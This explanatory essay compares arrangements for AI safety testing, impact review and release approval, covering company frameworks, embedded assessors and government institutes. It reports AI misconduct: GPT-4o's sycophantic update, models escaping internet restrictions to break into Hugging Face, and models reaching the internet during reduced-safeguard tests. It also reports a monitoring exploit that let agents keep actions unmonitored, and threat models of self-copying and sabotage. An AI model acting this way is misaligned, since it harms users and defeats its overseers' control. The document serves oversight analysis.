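# Coordinating safety evaluations, societal-impact reviews and deployment approvals for AI

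## Testing, impact review and approval as three separate tasks

Before an advanced AI system reaches the public, somebody must decide whether to release it. Somebody may also test it for dangerous behaviour, and somebody may study how it will affect people, but the testing and the study happen only if a company wants them or a law requires them.

A *safety evaluation* tests a model or system for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. The model is the trained program, and the system is the model plus the instructions, filters and interface that make it a product. A *societal-impact review* assesses how a system affects people's rights, work, health, fair treatment or public life in the setting where people use it. The *release decision* is the choice to make the system available, whoever makes that choice. An *approval* is a public authority's permission for a release or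 use that may not go ahead without it.

One body can do all three tasks, or several can share them. A company that builds a *frontier model*, a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, can test, review and release it without asking anyone, unless a government has taken over one of the tasks. Older fields divide similar work in various ways. For example, the committee that reviews the ethics of a drug trial is usually not the agency that licenses the drug. Another variant is the European Union's conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale.

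### A chatbot for schools

Suppose a company builds a homework chatbot on top of a frontier model and offers it to secondary schools.

The safety testers want to know whether a pupil can get the chatbot to explain how to make a poison by wording the request cleverly, and whether its filters block the tricks that pupils share. They can test this without a school, using the model, some computers and a few weeks, so they can finish before the first customer signs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI companies, sorts such tests by their aim. Maximal capability evaluations measure the worst a model could help with before anyone adds safeguards. Safeguard evaluations measure what still gets through afterwards, and testers should repeat them when the developer adds a tool or builds the model into a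 larger system, as the school chatbot's maker has done. An uplift study is a controlled trial in which one group attempts a task, such as the steps of a protocol for making a pathogen, with the model's help, and another group attempts it with web search only. The difference between the groups' results indicates the added risk.

The impact reviewers ask different questions. They want to know whether pupils learn more or hand in the chatbot's work, whether a pupil who writes poor English gets worse help than a classmate, and whether a lonely thirteen-year-old starts confiding in it, and who reads the logs. Laboratory tests can't answer these questions, because the answers vary with the school. The same model has quite different consequences in a class where the teacher allows ten minutes of supervised practice than in a school that has replaced its tutors. The evidence comes from classroom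 trials, interviews, complaints and a term or more of marks. Some effects appear only with wide adoption. For example, if half the schools in a country take up the chatbot, examiners may have to stop setting coursework.

Somebody then has to decide whether to release the chatbot at all, for which ages and on what conditions, and who will withdraw it if something goes wrong. Test scores and marks can inform this decision but can't settle it, because the decider has to weigh a small chance of something terrible against a large chance of something mildly useful. There may also be several deciders in a row, as when the company releases the model, an education authority signs the contract, and a head teacher switches it on.

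A chatbot's safety results are poor evidence of its effect on pupils, and vice versa. A chatbot that never gives out instructions for making poison may still widen the gap between strong and weak pupils, while one that teaches algebra very well may give out those instructions on a user's fortieth attempt.

### Three layers of evidence

In October 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that combines both kinds of evidence. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divides evaluation into three layers, which Weidinger and Isaac (2023) summarized in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*. *Capability* evaluation covers the system in isolation, which for misinformation means how often it produces false statements. *Human interaction* evaluation examines whether the people using the system come to believe the false statements, and whether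 some groups fare worse than others. *Systemic impact* evaluation covers the institutions around the system, where the harm might be a general loss of public trust.

The capability layer corresponds roughly to safety evaluation, and the outer two to societal-impact review. The match is inexact because an uplift study addresses a safety question by testing people as they use a model, and Weidinger and Isaac called the layers a matter of degree. They thought model developers were best placed to test capability, application developers and public authorities to assess use, and wider public stakeholders to forecast effects on society and the economy. For the school chatbot, that would mean the model's maker, then the chatbot company and the education authority, then perhaps teachers' unions, parents and academics.

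Of all the evaluations of generative AI that the team could collect, 85.6% concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. These shares are three years old and count evaluations rather than effort, so they shouldn't carry much weight now. But capability tests probably dominated because they are inexpensive, repeatable and possible before release, which is still true.

Google DeepMind's own follow-up showed the same tendency. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) described how the company tested its Gemini models. They distinguished development evaluations, which the builders run repeatedly to improve a model, from assurance evaluations, which use prompts the builders have never seen and come before a decision about public release. Most of this testing measured model outputs, as early indicators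 of later harm. The paper also argued against separating the people who study bias from the people who study bioweapons, since both groups need much the same methods, infrastructure and institutions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on human disagreement in labelling text, still sets out the layers from the 2023 proposal, with the same warning that capability tests alone are insufficient evidence of real-world harm. The proposal supplied a lasting vocabulary but left open who must act on the findings.

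Impact reviews are difficult to time. Weidinger and colleagues invoked the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people understand a technology's effects best after it has spread, when they have lost much of their power to shape it. The Frontier Model Forum places safety tests before deployment and evaluations of user impacts after it. An organisation that follows this division strictly makes its release decision without the impact review. Staged release reduces the problem. Google DeepMind reported using trusted testers for new products and running evaluations for particular countries or languages before entering new markets. Similarly, the school chatbot could be tested in twenty schools for a term before its release to two thousand others.

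### Sequential, parallel and joint review

Reviewers can work one after another (*sequential review*), at the same time but separately (*parallel review*), or in one procedure with one result (*joint review*).

Suppose testing takes 30 days and impact review takes 60. Together they take 90 days in sequence or 60 in parallel. If they run in parallel, however, testing may force a change to the system after the impact reviewers have spent 30 days studying the old version. If this happens one time in four, and the impact review then starts again on day 30, those cases finish on day 90 and the rest on day 60. The average is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 90 = 67.5 days.

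So parallel review still finishes 22.5 days sooner on average, and in this example it never finishes later than sequential review would. But a quarter of the time it wastes 30 days of impact work, an average of 7.5 days per system. The time saved may not justify this waste if impact reviewers are scarce, or if testing often ends in outright refusal and makes their work pointless. Where one review must come first, it should probably be the one that takes less work or the one more likely to force a change.

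Joint review is harder to schedule precisely, but it lets a tester who finds something odd on day 10 tell the impact reviewer that day, instead of in a report on day 30. Because it produces a single result, however, a serious concern about pupils can be reduced to one sentence in a document that is mostly about pathogens, and whoever decides on deployment may never learn that the reviewers disagreed.

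### Advising, vetoing and deciding

Whether the decision-maker must act on the findings is a separate question. An adviser reports findings that the decision-maker may ignore. A reviewer with a veto can stop a release but can't order one, whereas the decision-maker can do either.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes several arrangements between advice and veto among American federal agencies. The weakest is a law that allows consultation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies when it registers a pesticide, but this adds little because agencies can generally consult one another anyway. Under mandatory consultation, the deciding agency must ask for advice but has wide freedom over how to use it. A stronger rule also requires a public reply. Before the EPA issues pesticide regulations, it must seek the views of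 the secretaries of agriculture and health, and if they respond in writing within thirty days, it must publish their comments with its own response. Stronger still is a rule that makes the outside recommendation the default, as Congress did for hydropower licensing. The deciding agency may then depart from the recommendation only by showing that it conflicts with the agency's legal duties. The strongest arrangement is concurrence, which means, for example, that the Interior Department can't issue rules on coal-mining waste unless the EPA agrees.

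A reviewer's formal role can differ from its actual power. Under the Endangered Species Act, the wildlife agencies technically only advise on another agency's project. But an agency that disregards their advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so the advice works much like a veto. Conversely, a safety team with a formal veto could be under so much pressure to meet a launch date that it never uses it.

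Five questions, then, describe any of these arrangements, for AI as much as for medicines, dams or reactors:

1. Who tests?
2. Who reviews impact?
3. Who decides?
4. In what order?
5. What must the decider do with the findings?

### Two reviewers, two kinds of error

Reviewers sometimes approve a system that should have been stopped (a *wrongful approval*) or refuse one that should have gone ahead (a *wrongful refusal*). Adding a reviewer changes the rates of both errors, and whether each rises or falls depends on the decision rule.

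The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, worked this out for investment projects. In their "hierarchy" a project needs the approval of two bureaus, one after the other. In their "polyarchy" a project that one firm rejects gets a second chance at another firm. If a single reviewer accepts a given project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*², and the polyarchy with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*. The gap between them is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is positive unless the reviewer is certain to accept or certain to reject. The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. (They compared the two arrangements to circuits in parallel and in series. That concerns the decision rule, not the calendar: two AI reviewers can work in the same month and each still hold a veto.)

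Suppose each of two independent reviewers passes a harmful AI system 20% of the time and refuses a sound one 10% of the time. If both must approve a system, a harmful one passes 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and a sound one passes only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

| Arrangement | Wrongful approvals, of harmful systems | Wrongful refusals, of sound systems |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 20% | 10% |
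| Both must agree | 4% | 19% |
| Either one's approval suffices | 36% | 1% |
| Both must agree, and they always err together | 20% | 10% |
| Both must agree, but only one can see the harm | about 20% | 19% |

Which rule is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Among 100 systems, ten of them harmful, requiring both approvals lets through 0.4 harmful systems on average and blocks 17.1 sound ones, while requiring only one lets through 3.6 and blocks 0.9. The strict rule thus prevents 3.2 wrongful approvals but adds 16.2 wrongful refusals, so it is better if a wrongful approval is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That is surely the case for a model that might help somebody make a pathogen, but probably not for a homework chatbot whose worst fault is writing dull essays. Sah and Stiglitz also showed that the looser rule does relatively better as the share of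 good projects rises.

The last two rows of the table matter most for splitting safety from impact. Two reviewers who rely on the same benchmark or the same developer documents will tend to miss the same things, and at the extreme the second adds nothing. If each looks for a different harm, a harm that only one of them can see still gets past that reviewer 20% of the time, and the other stops it only by accident. A sound system still has two chances of being wrongly refused. Separate specialists are worth having because they look for things that nobody would otherwise look for, but they don't act as a check on each other, so the 4% miss rate doesn't apply to them.

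### The case for overlap

The classic defence of having two bodies do the same job comes from the political scientist Martin Landau. His *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) opens with an emergency landing in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem. Airliners are reliable because they have many spare ways of doing things, and Landau thought public agencies could be reliable for the same reason. He was attacking an administrative theory that favoured one function per agency and no duplication.

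Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about Landau's article, illustrates the problem with that theory with a calculation. A process of 100 steps, each 99% reliable and none with a backup, succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Landau, drawing on the mathematician John von Neumann, held that the chance of failure falls exponentially as redundancy increases. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes another of his points, that an organisation with the minimum number of parts can't detect its own errors. Presumably it has nothing to compare its results with.

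In AI review, a second tester for the same danger is a backup against wrongful approval but also adds a chance of rejecting a sound system. With five independent testers like the ones above, a harmful system would get past all of them about three times in 10,000, but a sound system would pass all five only 59% of the time. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extends Landau's theory to both types of error and applies it to NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle.

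Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, argued that NASA "virtually guaranteed" that loss by adopting efficiency as a criterion. That seems too strong, since lean organisations that got lucky had no disaster to study. Their practical advice is better. They wanted independent experts to search a plan for ways it could fail, separate minor failures from catastrophic ones, and add backups where a failure could end the entire programme. Applied to AI, this would mean duplicate testing for the few most dangerous abilities and a single review for most other things.

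Extra checkers can also backfire. Scott Sagan, writing about security forces, gave three reasons: a common fault can defeat several guards at once, each guard may shirk because the others are there, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three. Even moderate shirking can do damage. If two AI reviewers each relax because of the other and pass harmful systems 45% of the time instead of 20%, together they let through about 20% (0.45 × 0.45), the same as one careful reviewer alone. *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* fairly replies that such arguments call for careful thought about the number of guards but don't prove that additional guards bring no benefit.

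### The case for coordination

The law professors Freeman and Rossi accept much of the case for overlap between agencies. They agree that several agencies can bring more expertise, compete usefully and guard against one another's failures, but argue that agencies often fail to achieve these benefits. For example, fifteen federal agencies had a part in American food safety, and a government audit in 2008 found that their oversight was inconsistent and their coordination ineffective.

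Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging all the agencies works. A merger can simply move their disputes inside a single agency. The Department of Homeland Security combined more than forty agencies after the attacks of September 2001, and disputes over jurisdiction persisted.

They prefer tools that leave the agencies in place. Besides mandatory consultation, these include written agreements, a lead agency that runs the process, and rules that two agencies write together. Efforts to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land show how hard even the modest versions are. In 2005 Congress, tired of delays, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits, and the next year nine agencies signed an agreement with that department in the lead. Little changed, and applicants still had to go through the agencies one by one. In 2009 the agencies signed a new agreement that called for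 an integrated review with timelines and a single record. It gave the lead to the departments that manage the land, or to the energy regulator for other projects. Such agreements are generally unenforceable in court, and a disgruntled agency can stall one by refusing to cooperate.

Joint rules bind agencies more tightly. In 2009 carmakers faced fuel-economy standards from the federal highway safety agency, the prospect of greenhouse-gas standards from the EPA, and separate greenhouse-gas standards from California. The two federal agencies were about to use different computer models to estimate the cost of new technology, so they might have reached different limits from the same facts. Instead, they wrote one rule together. The work was slow and intensive, which may help explain why joint rules made up only 3.9% of federal rules in 2010. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS)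 later used Freeman and Rossi's study as the basis for an official recommendation covering joint rules, agreements and consultation.

Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against conflating overlap with coordination, which are separate choices. Two AI testers can cover the same danger without speaking, which keeps their errors independent, while a tester and an impact reviewer can talk every day about quite different work. Freeman and Rossi also describe a deliberate separation in American workplace safety, where one agency sets and enforces the standards and a separate commission hears the claims against employers, because Congress wanted the judging to be impartial. An AI evaluator who keeps the test prompts from the developer needs some of the same distance, because too much coordination would spoil the test.

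## How AI companies decide to release a model

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each test their own models, take advice from their own committees and make their own release decisions. Outsiders also test some models, and governments sometimes put pressure on companies over a launch, as the US government did before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. But each company usually does all three tasks itself, so the interesting differences are in how each divides the work internally.

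### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI moves a model through three stages, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During research, the model trains and runs in sandboxes, closed computing environments with no live internet access. During internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, it is available to other people and organisations. Before each new stage, the model must pass a safety review that also covers the safeguards.

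OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. OpenAI is looking for risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

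OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each danger except manipulation. In biology, a tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A tier 3 model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can run the whole process of making a threat without a human. OpenAI runs automated tests first. A low score can show that a model hasn't reached a new tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI then turns to slower evidence, such as attacks on the model by human experts and outside evaluations. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model had reached a tier when it couldn't rule that out.

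At OpenAI, the results of safety evaluations go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on catastrophic risk, the group makes recommendations that the company's leadership approves or rejects. When OpenAI updated the policy in April 2025, it explained that the group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then advises on whether the remaining risk is low enough.

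The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above the executives. It can delay a release, according to a document that OpenAI (2025) prepared for that year's Paris summit on AI. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed this testimony but pointed out that nobody outside knows when or why the committee stepped in. OpenAI therefore has one body that advises, one that decides and one that can at least delay a release, all within the same organisation.

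Pressure to release models may weaken these safety checks. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that testers were getting days with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The same month, OpenAI changed its policy to let it consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

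Societal-impact review plays only a small part in this process. Manipulation is the closest of the four dangers to a social effect, and OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory, expecting monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. That's reasonable for propaganda campaigns, which are hard to spot in a single answer, but it means OpenAI decides whether to release a model before most of the evidence exists. A homework chatbot that widened the gap between strong and weak pupils would not cause anywhere near 50 deaths, so some other team would have to identify the problem.

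### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, if tests showed that a model was too dangerous, the company would hold it back until it had adequate safeguards. The policy has loosened since. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without first defining the fourth in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the release decision together and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate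 oversight body.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, unlike OpenAI's, included harmful manipulation among the abilities to test for before release. It also covered weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. If a model reached a critical level, its developers had to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, and a corporate governance body had to accept that case before general release.

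Microsoft's framework of February 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Staff had to argue to executive officers that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk, and the officers or their delegates decided. Microsoft handled social effects under a separate responsible-AI standard, which has each product team fill in an impact assessment. This split is sensible because a product team knows who will use the product, which a model team often doesn't. But a problem that comes from the model can appear in many products and may look minor in each team's assessment.

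Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each decide for themselves whether to use outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI as using them "when available and feasible".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented release mistake was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a longer and unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

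The problem began in training, when OpenAI improves a finished model by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and adjusting the model towards answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and made other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

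The updated model then went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and so on, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Tests for deception and for false statements existed, but OpenAI used them more to track progress than to stop anything.
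- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff also chatted with the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

None of OpenAI's pre-launch checks measured sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made any of that work part of the launch process.

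The model's test results were good, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI relied on the results and released it, a decision it later described this way: "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call." By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

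Expert testers' hunches are often wrong, and a company that delayed a release for every one would release very little. OpenAI's mistake was to count the A/B test as independent evidence. Users' approval had helped train the model, and the test then used their approval to help judge whether the training had worked. A model that has learned to please people will do well in a trial that measures whether people are pleased, so the test was likely to miss a fault that the same signal had helped cause. Only the expert testers assessed the model in a different way, and their role was advisory.

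OpenAI promised to start treating personality, deception, reliability and false statements as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

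### Did the change work?

OpenAI did add the missing test for sycophancy. The system card for GPT-5, the safety document published with the model in August 2025, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. According to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models that month, and most of the models in Anthropic's tests were still sycophantic to some degree, with the exception of OpenAI's o3.

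A test for sycophancy only catches sycophancy, however, and in 2026 OpenAI ran into other problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. This time the company found the problem while only some of its employees had the model, mostly because it had staged the release and much less because of better foresight.

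OpenAI has also become more willing to wait. By November 2026 it had paused some training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But these pauses were about cyberattacks and misbehaving agents, so they are weak evidence on whether a tester's unease about a chatbot's manner would stop a launch today. The May 2026 framework relies on monitoring to address manipulation, which suggests that social effects still count for less before release than the dangers that have tiers.

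### Who reports on social effects

Most public evidence on the social effects of AI models comes from outside the companies that develop them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, draws on 186 reports that developers issued with their models, 183 sources of post-release evaluations, and interviews with developers. It covers bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour practices, among other subjects. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

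This division of labour may not work, because only the developer knows where the training data came from, what the training cost, and under what conditions people moderated the content. The interviews indicated that developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a regulator.

The study measured reporting, so a company that tests for bias and keeps the results private would look the same as one that never tested. Some of the decline may therefore be due to growing secrecy. Either way, evaluations that outsiders make after a model's release can influence only later release decisions.

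### Risks before release

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a check just before public release is too late for some of the worst risks.

A powerful AI model can do harm before release, while it is still on the company's own computers. Release testing makes more sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. Thieves may steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or employees may secretly misuse it. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to machines outside the company's control. This last harm could occur even during training. METR added that training is harder to undo than release. A company can take a model off the public internet, but somebody can steal the weights as long as they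 exist.

METR considered release testing necessary. It also wanted companies to forecast what a model would be able to do, test it before widespread internal use, secure its weights, monitor what it does inside the company, and tell the public more about all of this.

In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A release review could not have prevented this, because the models were still being tested internally. OpenAI largely conceded this the next month in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond its Preparedness Framework. It reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned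 to deploy. It also expanded its monitoring of models in training, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### Embedded assessors

OpenAI's monitors still report to OpenAI. To address this, Charnock and colleagues propose *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses have long had inspectors on site. Someone who tests a model through an external connection learns how it answers, while an embedded assessor can also learn whether the alarms work, whether anyone reads them, and what permissions the company's own AI agents have.

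Early trials were small but productive. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched every hole affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

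A separate investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was more difficult. The team had six days on site, couldn't question the model involved, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

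In September, the chief executives of both companies promised to go further. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) described three tiers of outside evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, also gets employee-like access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that the six METR staff at Anthropic may not share their work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

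OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert human control, and described its arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and published the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

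| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | On a par with Anthropic's own risk teams, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and transcripts |
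| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they affected the conclusions |
| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about internal-only models |

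OpenAI can also ask for a delay before findings are published. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September included time to fix findings before publication. The November protocols also provide for disclosure periods. A short delay is normal in computer security, where publishing an unpatched hole helps attackers, but it is harder to justify for other findings.

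Critics said OpenAI had fallen well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody has access to "internal Slack", the company's messaging system. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four pilots but objected that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is probably the most serious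 objection.

Embedding assessors in the company is a partly convincing reply to METR's 2025 argument. It suits the third danger, misbehaving agents, which most of the work so far has addressed. Assessors could also examine protection against theft, which Charnock and colleagues recommend as a later extension. Secret misuse by the company's leaders is the hardest case, because they control the assessors' access.

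### When the company keeps the decision

These terms give nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI a veto. The influence of separate evaluators therefore depends on how often the company acts on their findings.

Suppose the company and independent outsiders each miss 20% of harmful models, like the two reviewers in the earlier example. If the company always acts on the outsiders' warnings, 4% of harmful models get through. If it acts on half of them, 12% do (0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5)). If it acts on none, 20% do, the same as with no outside review.

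The monitoring pilots show that separating reviewers from developers helps to find faults. OpenAI had good reason to look for gaps in its own monitoring, yet two outside reviewers still found several in three weeks. The GPT-4o update shows that finding faults isn't enough, since the people who decided on the release heard the testers' doubts and went ahead anyway.

Publishing a warning is one way to get a company to act on it, because ignoring a public warning is embarrassing. The redaction terms therefore matter a great deal, and the ban on publishing about internal-only models is a real loss, because OpenAI could still stop the release of those models. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch. This avoids the usual weakness of outside advice if the committee gets the report in time.

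Charnock and colleagues go further and propose that the company publish a reply to each report, with a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts. Like the EPA's duty to answer comments on its pesticide rules, this would require a response without changing who makes the decision.

A company will also act on some warnings more readily than others. A gap in its monitoring is easy to fix, and the company wants it fixed anyway. But if a popular chatbot is bad for the people who enjoy it, the company has to give up something its customers like to fix the problem. An outside evaluator without a veto is therefore likely to have the least influence on this kind of harm. OpenAI also has the fewest outsiders working on it, since its first four assessments all concern alignment and safeguards.

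## British and American government testing institutes

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, but neither can block a release. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

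UK AISI has never presented itself as a gatekeeper. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained that the institute was not a regulator, that its tests gave early warnings rather than certifying models as safe or unsafe, and that developers would still decide whether to release. One reason AISI has given is that the science is too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe. CAISI has no more authority than AISI. According to Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. CAISI is also much smaller. Transformer put CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, and reported that AISI had almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff.

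### How a test runs

Each test starts with an agreement that the company is free to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI reports more than 40 evaluations so far, but that figure doesn't measure how often companies changed anything as a result.

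The company then provides the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that, under the May agreements, the company may provide a version with reduced or removed safeguards, and CAISI may test again after release. Maximal capability evaluations need such a version because a filter can hide a skill that users may later find a way to access. Reducing safeguards also makes the test itself more dangerous. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had reached the public internet during outside evaluations with reduced safeguards, including one that AISI was running.

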